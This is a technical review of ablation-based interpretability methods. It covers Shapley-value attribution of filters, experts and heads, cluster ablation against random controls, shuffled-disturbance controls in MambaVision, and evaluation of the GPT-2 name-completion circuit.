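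They compared the Shapley ranking with three simpler ones for four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell). The simpler rankings ordered filters by the size of their weights, the strength of their activity, or the damage from removing each filter alone. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values generally harmed recognition of the class more than removing the top filters from the other rankings. The comparison with single removals is the most informative, because those scores come from the same kind of ablation and differ only in leaving out the averaging.

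Shapley values can also be calculated for performance measures other than accuracy on ordinary images. SqueezeNet was much worse at recognising the gender of Black women, so Ghorbani and Zou calculated each filter's value for accuracy on a set of faces balanced by race and gender. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. In Inception-v3, they also looked for filters that make the network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. Removing 16 filters lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7 percentage points, and the network remained vulnerable to attacks designed for the modified network. The filters' values for vulnerability to attack had a rank correlation of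 only 0.3 with their values for accuracy.

A second SqueezeNet, trained with dropout, could lose almost half of its filters, starting with those with the lowest Shapley values, before its performance suffered. But removing the 30 filters with the highest values could still destroy its performance. Dropout therefore seems to have added redundancy without removing the network's dependence on a few filters.

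### From lesioned worms to language models

Neuroscientists had used Shapley values to analyse damage well before 2020. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues questioned whether single lesions can explain even simple nervous systems. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates the values from experiments that damage several elements at once.

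In living animals, researchers can rarely test every combination. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed other researchers' experiments, which used lasers to destroy sensory neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Eight pairs of neurons have 256 combinations, but they had results for only 31 and predicted the rest with a statistical model. One pair, ASE, contributed most to finding all four chemicals studied. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that worms would on average find the chemicals more easily without it. This fits other experiments showing that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the same method to stroke patients, with 150 brain areas as the players.

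In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight "experts", which are alternative MLP blocks, and a router sends each token to two of them. They estimated the Shapley values of all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. They ranked the experts using simple tasks such as adding seven-digit numbers, then tested the arithmetic ranking on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where the intact model scored about 65%.

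Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing just one with a high value lowered it about as much. Without the top 40, accuracy fell to zero. Dixit and colleagues compared the highest-ranked experts only with the lowest-ranked ones, not with random ones, so it is hard to tell how fragile the model is in general. The contrast is clearer within the first layer, where removing one particular expert lowered average accuracy on the original tasks by 16%, while removing the other seven made no significant difference.

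Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, tested whether such rankings are specific to a task. They calculated the Shapley value of each of the 144 attention heads in BERT and in the similar model RoBERTa for judging 67 grammatical constructions, and grouped constructions that relied on similar heads. They then removed the ten heads most important for one construction and tested the others. In three of the six BERT groups they examined, the damage was significantly greater within the group than outside it. They found such a difference in only two of 125 random groups.

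The sign of a head's Shapley value can be a poor guide to whether removing the head will help. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads in models of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Zeroing a few of the most positive or most negative heads increased the number of correct predictions, by up to 271 in the largest model. Zeroing more made performance collapse. In the 3-billion-parameter model, zeroing 200 of the most positive heads or 100 of the most negative caused this collapse on one task, whereas zeroing random heads caused a gradual decline.

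Some recent methods save time by skipping ablation. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts from records of which ones the router selects together, and *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads by how varied their attention patterns are, individually and in pairs. These scores may be useful for choosing what to delete, but they measure activity, and a head can be very active without affecting the answer.

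### What fairness leaves out

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises using Shapley values to explain how much a model relies on each input. Several of its objections also apply to using them for a model's components.

One problem is that the average includes situations that never occur. If one input is always the product of two others, for example, calculating the values requires testing the model on combinations that break this rule. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but appeared fair on the artificial data used by a Shapley method. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly argues that some sets of inputs should not count at all. In Inception-v3, filters get nearly all their credit in networks that are missing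 up to a tenth of their filters, because beyond that point accuracy is too low to fall much further. But a network missing 1,000 random filters is very different from the one people use. Two networks could behave identically when intact but have different Shapley values because their performance degrades differently as filters are removed.

Fakhar and Hilgetag still consider multiple lesions necessary, because single lesions did not reveal the importance of neuron 0. Kumar and colleagues discuss another response, which is to average over only some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. This means giving up the axiom of equal treatment, and they object that the results then depend on how much the researcher already knows about the causes.

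Averaging also doesn't remove the influence of the replacement value, which affects every V(S) in the formula. Fekete and Bjerva used zeros, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate a head's importance from the harm done by an unfamiliar value.

The axioms are rules for dividing credit, and a network may not work in a way that suits such a division. Kumar and colleagues quote two game theorists who describe the additivity axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They also show that when a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets an equal share of the result, regardless of its size. The shares also depend on what counts as a player. If a task needs both A and B, each gets one half. If a researcher instead treats B as two parts that are both needed, A's share falls to one third, even though the network is the same.

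Defenders of the method largely accept this limit. Dixit and colleagues write that the method can show what each unit does but not how. They also write that single values cannot reveal redundancy, and they recommend measuring interactions to detect it. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the values as a first step in finding which elements to study more closely. In their study, they used the ranking to select the connections around neuron 0, then recorded the neurons' activity during the game to work out how inhibition kept neuron 0 quiet.

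## Neuron clusters and network blocks tested against random removals

Ghorbani and Zou compared their most valuable filters with random ones from the whole network, not from the same layers. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) used a stricter control, removing the same number of random neurons from the same layer. They asked whether a trained network contains modules, which are groups of neurons connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest, and whether such groups matter more than arbitrary ones.

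### Finding clusters in the weights

They represented the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. To judge a division of the graph into k clusters, they calculated its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

The sum runs over the clusters X. W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave the cluster, and vol(X) adds up the strengths of all edges at each of its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, so a low value means the clusters are well separated.

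Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes far too long in a graph of this size, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It derives a matrix from the graph and uses k of the matrix's eigenvectors as coordinates, which places strongly connected neurons close together. A standard algorithm then groups neurons with nearby coordinates.

This procedure returns clusters for any network, even a random one. Filan and colleagues therefore trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers, deleted 90% of the weights, and compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. With four clusters, all ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) had a lower n-cut than every one of their copies. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on MNIST and one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10. Among networks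 trained with dropout, the counts rose to ten for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10.

The clusters were still far from separate. Even in the Fashion-MNIST networks trained with dropout, about 43% of a cluster's connection strength was in links to neurons outside it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which replaced the 2020 paper, used 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies.

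### Removing a cluster or a random group

N-cut measures only the wiring, so Filan and colleagues used ablation to test whether the clusters matter for performance. They divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters and split each cluster by layer, because early and late layers represent different things. They removed each resulting group by setting its incoming weights to zero, and did the same to 100 random groups of equal size from the same layer. They called a group important if it made up at least 5% of its layer and removing it lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point and by more than removing any of the 100 random groups did.

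Of the 24 groups, 14 did more damage than every random group, and nine met all three conditions. Four of the 24 show how much the results varied:

| Group | Share of its layer | Accuracy lost (points) | Average loss for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, cluster 3 | 24.5% | 18.7 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, cluster 0 | 25.0% | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Layer 2, cluster 2 | 46.1% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Layer 3, cluster 9 | 12.1% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

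The first two groups are almost the same size and come from the same layer, but removing one did over three times as much damage as removing the other. Removing the last group also caused a larger loss than removing any of the 100 random groups, but that loss was so small that it hardly matters, so requiring a minimum loss was sensible.

Filan and colleagues also removed important groups in pairs. Removing the second and third groups in the table together lowered performance by 20.1 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. For other pairs, the combined effect was smaller than the sum. Removing one group in layer 4 lowered performance by 1.4 points on its own, but did no further damage once cluster 3 of layer 1 was gone. Filan and colleagues conjecture that in such cases the later group gets its useful information from the earlier one.

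### Importance and coherence in larger networks

These removals involved a single small network. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to six kinds of image classifier, the largest trained on ImageNet. They clustered each network's neurons in four ways, using either the weights between neurons or the correlation in their activity, and grouping neurons either across the whole network or one layer at a time.

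They reasoned that if a group of neurons is the only one performing a necessary subtask, removing it should harm the network. They called this property importance and measured it as the drop in accuracy. If the group performs only that subtask, its neurons should also respond to related things, a property they called coherence and measured in three ways:

- the difference between the class that loses the most accuracy and the class that loses the least when the group is missing;
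- how strongly a single image, optimised for this purpose, can excite the whole group;
- how decisively the network assigns that image to one class.

For each cluster, they took 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and worked out the cluster's percentile p among them, with low values for the most important or coherent clusters. They then combined the percentiles of a network's n clusters into the Fisher statistic:

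F = −(1/n) Σ log p

If clusters were no different from random groups, F would average 0.98. It rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top, but clusters at the bottom hardly lower it. If half of the clusters each caused more damage when removed than all 19 of their random groups, and the other half each caused less than all 19, F would still be about 1.86. Hod and colleagues therefore also calculated an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the mean damage from removing its random groups. A value above 1 means that the average cluster matters more than a random group.

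They ran the removal experiments on five of the six kinds of network. The ranges below cover the four ways of clustering.

| Network | F for importance | Effect measure for importance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46 to 2.13 | 0.88 to 1.12 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 to 1.73 | 0.81 to 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 to 1.56 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66 to 2.54 | 1.06 to 1.21 |
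| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29 to 1.42 | 0.93 to 0.98 |

F exceeded 0.98 in all 20 settings, but the effect measure exceeded 1 in only seven, including all four for VGG-16. Clustering therefore tends to find some groups that are unusually important, but the typical cluster is often no more important than a random group. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which fits the F results better than the effect measures. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for screening, to find groups that deserve closer study.

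The results for coherence were also mixed. In 16 of 20 settings, the effect measure was above 1, meaning that a single image could excite a cluster more strongly than a random group. This is partly expected when the clusters come from correlated activity, since neurons whose activity varies together will probably respond to the same image. But clusters based on weights alone also passed in both ImageNet networks that Hod and colleagues tested this way.

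The clusters did not specialise in particular classes, though. In all 20 settings, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes, on average, than removing a random group did. Zhou and colleagues had found single channels that mattered mainly for bedrooms or youth hostels, whereas these clusters may detect features that many classes share.

Comparing a cluster with random groups of the same size from the same layer rules out size and depth as reasons for its importance, but not redundancy. If several neurons are near-copies of one another, clustering will probably put them together, so removing the cluster removes every copy, while removing a random group leaves some in place. The cluster would then seem important even if it performed no distinct subtask.

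Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that redundancy alone explains the results. Clusters based on correlated activity should contain more copies than clusters based on weights, but they were not reliably more important. Networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights should contain fewer copies, but their clusters often scored higher. The second argument is weaker, because F for importance rose for only two of the four clustering methods and fell for the other two.

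### Clusters created by training

Ordinary networks may be too entangled for clusters to show clear roles. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured separation as the share of the squared weights that lie inside clusters. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network divided into two clusters, this share was 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. They then trained networks with an extra reward for keeping weights inside four chosen clusters, and zeroed either one cluster or all but one.

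One cluster in the resulting CIFAR-10 network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Parts of an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, so the training may not have caused this specialisation. In the language model Gemma, further trained on chemistry questions, parts of both the modular and the ordinary versions showed hardly any specialisation by type of question, and separating the clusters did not make them more specialised.

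Modularity did make circuits smaller. When Golechha and colleagues deleted every connection that was unnecessary for recognising a given class, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks kept on average 61% more parameters than the modular ones. The missing connections between clusters cannot directly account for this difference, since they made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters.

### Shuffling the disturbance itself

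Removing a cluster of highly active neurons changes the input to later layers more than removing the same number of random neurons, and this larger disturbance may cause extra damage regardless of what information is lost. Some studies of language-model circuits match random removals by component type as well as number, but this does not equalise the disturbance either.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, equalised it directly. MambaVision is an image classifier whose later layers combine two kinds of block. Attention blocks compare image patches with each other, and Mamba blocks process the patches in sequence while updating a running summary. The three sizes of the model, T, S and B, have 12, 12 and 15 such blocks. Kousar and Zia tested each block on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

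They ablated a block by replacing its output x with its mean x̄. Because the block adds its output to the residual stream, this is the same as adding the disturbance

Δ = x̄ − x

to the stream. Accuracy may fall because later layers need the information in x, or because they are sensitive to any disturbance of that size at that point. To separate the two, Kousar and Zia made a control for every ablation:

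1. They calculated Δ for each patch of each image. It is a list of numbers, one for each channel.
2. They put the numbers into a random order, using the same order for every patch and image.
3. They left the block's output in place and added the shuffled list to it.

The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which does not depend on their order. For example, the lists (3, −4, 0) and (0, 3, −4) both have size 5. The shuffled disturbance also enters the residual stream at the same place as the real one. Shuffling changes its direction, however, so it no longer cancels the block's output. Later layers still receive the block's information, along with an irrelevant disturbance as large as the one from the ablation.

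The difference in damage is the content effect:

C = accuracy with the shuffled disturbance − accuracy with the real ablation

Kousar and Zia averaged it over ten shuffles. A positive C means that losing the block's information does more harm than an equally large irrelevant disturbance.

Shuffling can move a large number into a channel that normally carries only small ones, which might create an off-distribution state and exaggerate the damage from the control. Kousar and Zia therefore made a second control in which they kept the numbers in order and flipped the signs of about half of them at random. This preserves the size of the disturbance in every channel. This control is weaker because the channels whose signs stay the same receive exactly the real ablation.

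### Single blocks in MambaVision

Removing a single block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and shuffled disturbances lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The interval with flipped signs was similar. Before the main experiment, Kousar and Zia decided to treat an average effect as equivalent to zero if its interval lay within 0.10 points of zero. That margin is reasonable because the ten shuffles of a single block differed from one another by 0.10 to 0.24 points.

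Removing one block worsened performance by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block, but the shuffled disturbance worsened it by 1.29 points. This block's disturbance was also the largest relative to the residual stream. In an ordinary ablation study, the block would rank as the most important in the model on the removal result alone.

Where a disturbance occurs matters as well as its size. Two other blocks received disturbances of about the same relative size, but removing one reduced performance by 0.58 points, compared with 0.08 for the other.

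Kousar and Zia also replaced a block's output with its output for another image, which avoids unnatural values. The blocks ranked almost exactly as they had when outputs were replaced with their means, but the damage was generally somewhat greater. This would be expected if the damage depends on the size of the disturbance. The difference between two independent outputs has twice the variance of one output's difference from the mean, so the disturbance is about √2 times as large.

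A control that always did as much damage as the real ablation would be useless, so Kousar and Zia tested two classifiers that use attention but no Mamba blocks. The results in DeiT-Small show that the method can detect content: removing the second layer caused a drop of 9.7 points and the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 5.4, a content effect of 4.2 points. The largest positive effect in Swin-T was 1.0 point.

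Some effects in the other direction were even larger. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled disturbance a drop of 10.1. Positive and negative effects cancel when averaged over blocks, so DeiT-Small's average was only −0.11. After correction for multiple tests, the content effect was significant in seven of DeiT-Small's 12 layers and eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks, but in no more than two blocks of any MambaVision model.

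Even this comparison may be unfair to MambaVision. If removing a block costs only 0.1 points, the removal cannot do a whole point more damage than a shuffled disturbance. Kousar and Zia therefore scaled the content effects by the damage:

R = √[ Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² ]

Here d is the accuracy lost by removing a block, and v is the sampling variance of C. Subtracting v corrects for noise, which makes squared effects look larger. R is 0 if shuffled disturbances reproduce the damage from removing each block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

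| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | R |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 0.91 |

MambaVision is much like Swin-T on this scale, but unlike Swin-T, it loses little performance when any one block is removed. The estimates are uncertain, especially for MambaVision-B, where the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.46.

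DeiT-Small's high R also calls for some caution, because the formula squares C. A layer where shuffling is more harmful than removal therefore raises R just as much as one where removal is more harmful. The first layer provides about three quarters of DeiT-Small's total, and without it the per-layer figures give an R of about 0.46.

The result also depended on the performance measure. In almost every block of MambaVision-T, real and shuffled disturbances had slightly but significantly different effects on the log-probability of the right class. Their effects on that class's rank among the 1,000 possible answers were nearly the same. Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks' content affected the model's confidence more than which classes it preferred.

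They also found that one shuffle is not enough to estimate the content effect reliably. In Swin-T's first block, a single shuffle gave an effect of 1.65 points, while the average over ten shuffles was 0.32 points.

### Removing all blocks of one type

The blocks' content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia removed all the Mamba blocks or all the attention blocks together. Across the three models, this did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added up. The accuracy losses in MambaVision-T, in percentage points, were as follows:

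| | Six Mamba blocks | Six attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six single removals | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| All six removed together | 3.9 | 20.6 |
| All six disturbed, each with its own shuffle | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| All six disturbed, with shared shuffles | 1.8 | 7.8 |

The last row is the fairer control. Disturbances from different blocks may point in similar directions and so add up in the residual stream. Two disturbances of size 1 combine to size 2 if they point the same way, but only to about 1.4 if they are at right angles. Giving each block its own shuffle destroys this alignment, while using the same shuffle for all blocks of the same type within a stage of the network preserves it.

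Shared shuffles did more damage, but for the attention blocks a gap of almost 13 points remained between the control and the real removal. The size, location and alignment of the disturbances therefore cannot explain most of the loss. The blocks evidently carry information that others of the same type can partly replace, similar to the compensation researchers have found in language models.

The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks. For nine of the 66 pairs in MambaVision-T, removing both blocks together did significantly more damage than removing them separately, and all nine pairs consisted of two blocks of the same type. But when Kousar and Zia applied shared shuffles to the four strongest pairs, the real removal caused clearly more excess damage than the shuffles in only one pair.

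A similar pattern appeared inside the Mamba blocks, whose settings normally change with the image. Fixing these settings in one block at a time reduced performance by at most 0.23 points, while fixing them in all six reduced it by 1.14. To check that the method could detect a real dependence, Kousar and Zia fixed the settings in a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences, a task that requires the settings to change with the input. The model's copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero.

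Within each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba blocks come before all the attention blocks, so the difference between 20.6 and 3.9 points could come from depth rather than from attention mattering more than Mamba. Separating the effects of depth and block type would require models that place the blocks in a different order.

The shuffled control also does not control for direction. If later layers are especially sensitive to the direction in which a block writes, the measured content effect will include the extra damage this causes, regardless of what information the block carries. A content effect near zero also doesn't show that a block is useless, since other blocks may be able to replace what it contributes.

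The result also depends on the images. On clean images, removing MambaVision-T's first Mamba block did 0.08 points more damage than the shuffled disturbance, which was not a significant difference. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to the images, the difference rose to 4.1 points. Noise had the opposite effect for the block whose removal did the most damage on clean images, and the shuffled disturbance became 4.0 points more harmful than the removal.

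## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Removing a block of MambaVision shows how much the model's accuracy depends on that block, but not what the block does. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find out both for a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is usually called indirect object identification.

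Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They argue that the model does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 heads.

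### Seven groups of heads

Wang et al. traced the circuit backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. For each head, they replaced its normal output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They kept every other head's output at its normal value, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP blocks. The heads that changed the logit difference most formed the last stage of the circuit. They then looked for earlier heads that affect the inputs of those heads, and so on back towards the start of the network.

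The search produced seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first mention |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal using what the previous-token heads copied |
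| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Copy names mainly when the regular name movers are missing |

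Ablation alone would not have revealed these roles. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They speculate that the negative name movers protect the model from being very confident when it is wrong.

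The S-inhibition heads carry two signals: which name is repeated and where its first mention is. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs for altered sentences. When the altered sentence repeated a random name in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it still repeated "John" but swapped the positions of the first two names, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model now tended to answer "John". Reversing both signals gave −3.16. A simple sum roughly fits all the results:

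logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Because the replacement values carried specific false information, this experiment could show what the heads' output represents as well as how much it matters.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

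Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads had no assigned role. Together, these ablations left 1.1% of all combinations of head and position intact.

"Interpretability in the Wild" replaced each removed output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of all of them. The paper also calculated a separate mean for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. The replacement therefore preserved the grammar of the sentence but not the information needed to choose between the names.

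The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of the full 3.56. Wang and colleagues measured this with the circuit's 26 attention heads and all the MLP blocks running. When they removed every MLP block except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how information moves between words, but not everything the model needs for the task.

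A circuit with only 13 heads did even better on this test. It left out the negative and backup name movers and three of the less clear-cut heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. Judged by faithfulness alone, this smaller circuit would be better, even though it omits heads that clearly affect the answer.

Completeness is meant to detect such omissions. The circuit C should resemble the model M both when intact and when any set K of the circuit's heads is missing from both:

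incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the mean logit difference. Suppose either of two circuits is enough for the task and C is only one of them. If K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still solves the task. The necessity score described earlier corresponds to the special case where K is all of C.

Testing every possible K would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets that a step-by-step search had selected to maximize incompleteness. The full circuit did well on the first two, unlike the 13-head circuit. But it did about as badly as the smaller circuit on the sets from the search, with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what was missing.

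Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to make a difference, at least after some other set K has been removed:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The test removes a set K of other heads first because redundant heads can hide each other's effects. For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads are already missing. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, but this standard is lenient because the researcher can choose K separately for each head to make it look important. For two backup heads, the logit difference fell only from 0.45 to 0.41.

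The absolute value also hides the direction of the change. With the other two name movers already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, even though this head's role is to copy the right answer. Other heads may have more than compensated for its loss.

The best evidence outside these tests comes from a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the right name should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted short sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting the same sentences about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

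### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues kept this circuit fixed and varied the faithfulness test. They identified six choices that a researcher has to make:

| Choice | Main options | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons or learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or complete paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean or a resampled value | Mean |
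| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal prompt, or restore it in an altered one | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The last two choices together determine what counts as a good result. In a normal prompt, ablating the circuit should make performance drop sharply, while ablating everything else should preserve it. In an altered prompt, restoring the circuit's original activity should bring back the right answer, while restoring everything else should not.

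Two of these four experiments measure faithfulness, but they are not equivalent. If the researcher restores the circuit's activity in an altered prompt, the signal can also spread through connections outside the circuit. Ablating those connections in a normal prompt confines the signal to the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies of this kind and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

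They then changed parts of the original test and calculated the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered:

| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though significantly so only for nodes |
| Ablate at all positions outside the circuit's heads or edges, without distinguishing specified positions | Lower |
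| Calculate the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher than with the other order |

The edge results are the most troubling. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, so ablating all other connections at those positions is the test that best matches their hypothesis. The median score was well over 100%, so the circuit typically favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is also a failure to reproduce the model, since the omitted connections must normally weaken the model's tendency to favor that name.

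Testing individual edges instead of whole components does not always raise a circuit's score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence in five Pythia models. Keeping only the selected edges lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping all outgoing edges of the selected components. The extra edges evidently contributed much of the accuracy in those circuits, whereas they lowered the score in the name-completion circuit.

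The original study reported a logit difference of 3.10 for the circuit in the faithfulness test, but 2.62 in the minimality results. This inconsistency may be partly because Wang and colleagues calculated the means from only about seven sentences per template, so a different sample could have changed the score.

### Averages and single prompts

Even the order of two calculations matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts first and then calculated a percentage. Miller and colleagues also tried calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging. Two prompts with invented numbers show why the results can differ:

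| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (invented) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 (invented) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 500% |
| Averages first, then the percentage | 2.1 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Percentages first, then the average | | | 287.5% |

The first method makes the circuit look almost perfect, although it matches the model on neither prompt. The second lets a prompt dominate the result when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the model's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.002, the circuit would recover 50,000% of it. If the difference were −0.2, because the model gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit, the circuit would recover −500% because it favors the right name.

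Miller and colleagues found that some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, regard this variation as largely harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to occur when the model's own response is small, as with the second invented prompt, and attribute them to how researchers define the score. This explanation is convincing for the extreme scores but less so for the variation among the middle half of the prompts, which by definition excludes the extremes.

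Averages also hide whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 prompts for the same task, and the model it studies gets only 640 of them wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on almost 99% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's task depends partly on the ablation used to test it. Their best evidence is the tiny compiled transformer described earlier, which outputs the share of characters so far that are x. Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. An MLP block in the first layer feeds an attention head in the second, and the head also receives the input directly. This direct connection seems dispensable under resampling but essential under zeroing.

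Replacing the connection's value with its value on another input, such as z, w, w, y, x, preserves the correct position information, while replacing it with zeros does not. A researcher who resamples would therefore leave the connection out of the circuit, and one who uses zeros would include it. Both are right, because the first is studying how the model handles what varies between inputs, while the second is also studying how it gets the position information.

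The choice of replacement values can also change what a score means in trained models. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all of the model's activations with their means gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because those activations favored a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model was replaced this way. The work that identified the circuit aimed to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to isolate everything it needs to answer, so this score does not refute it.

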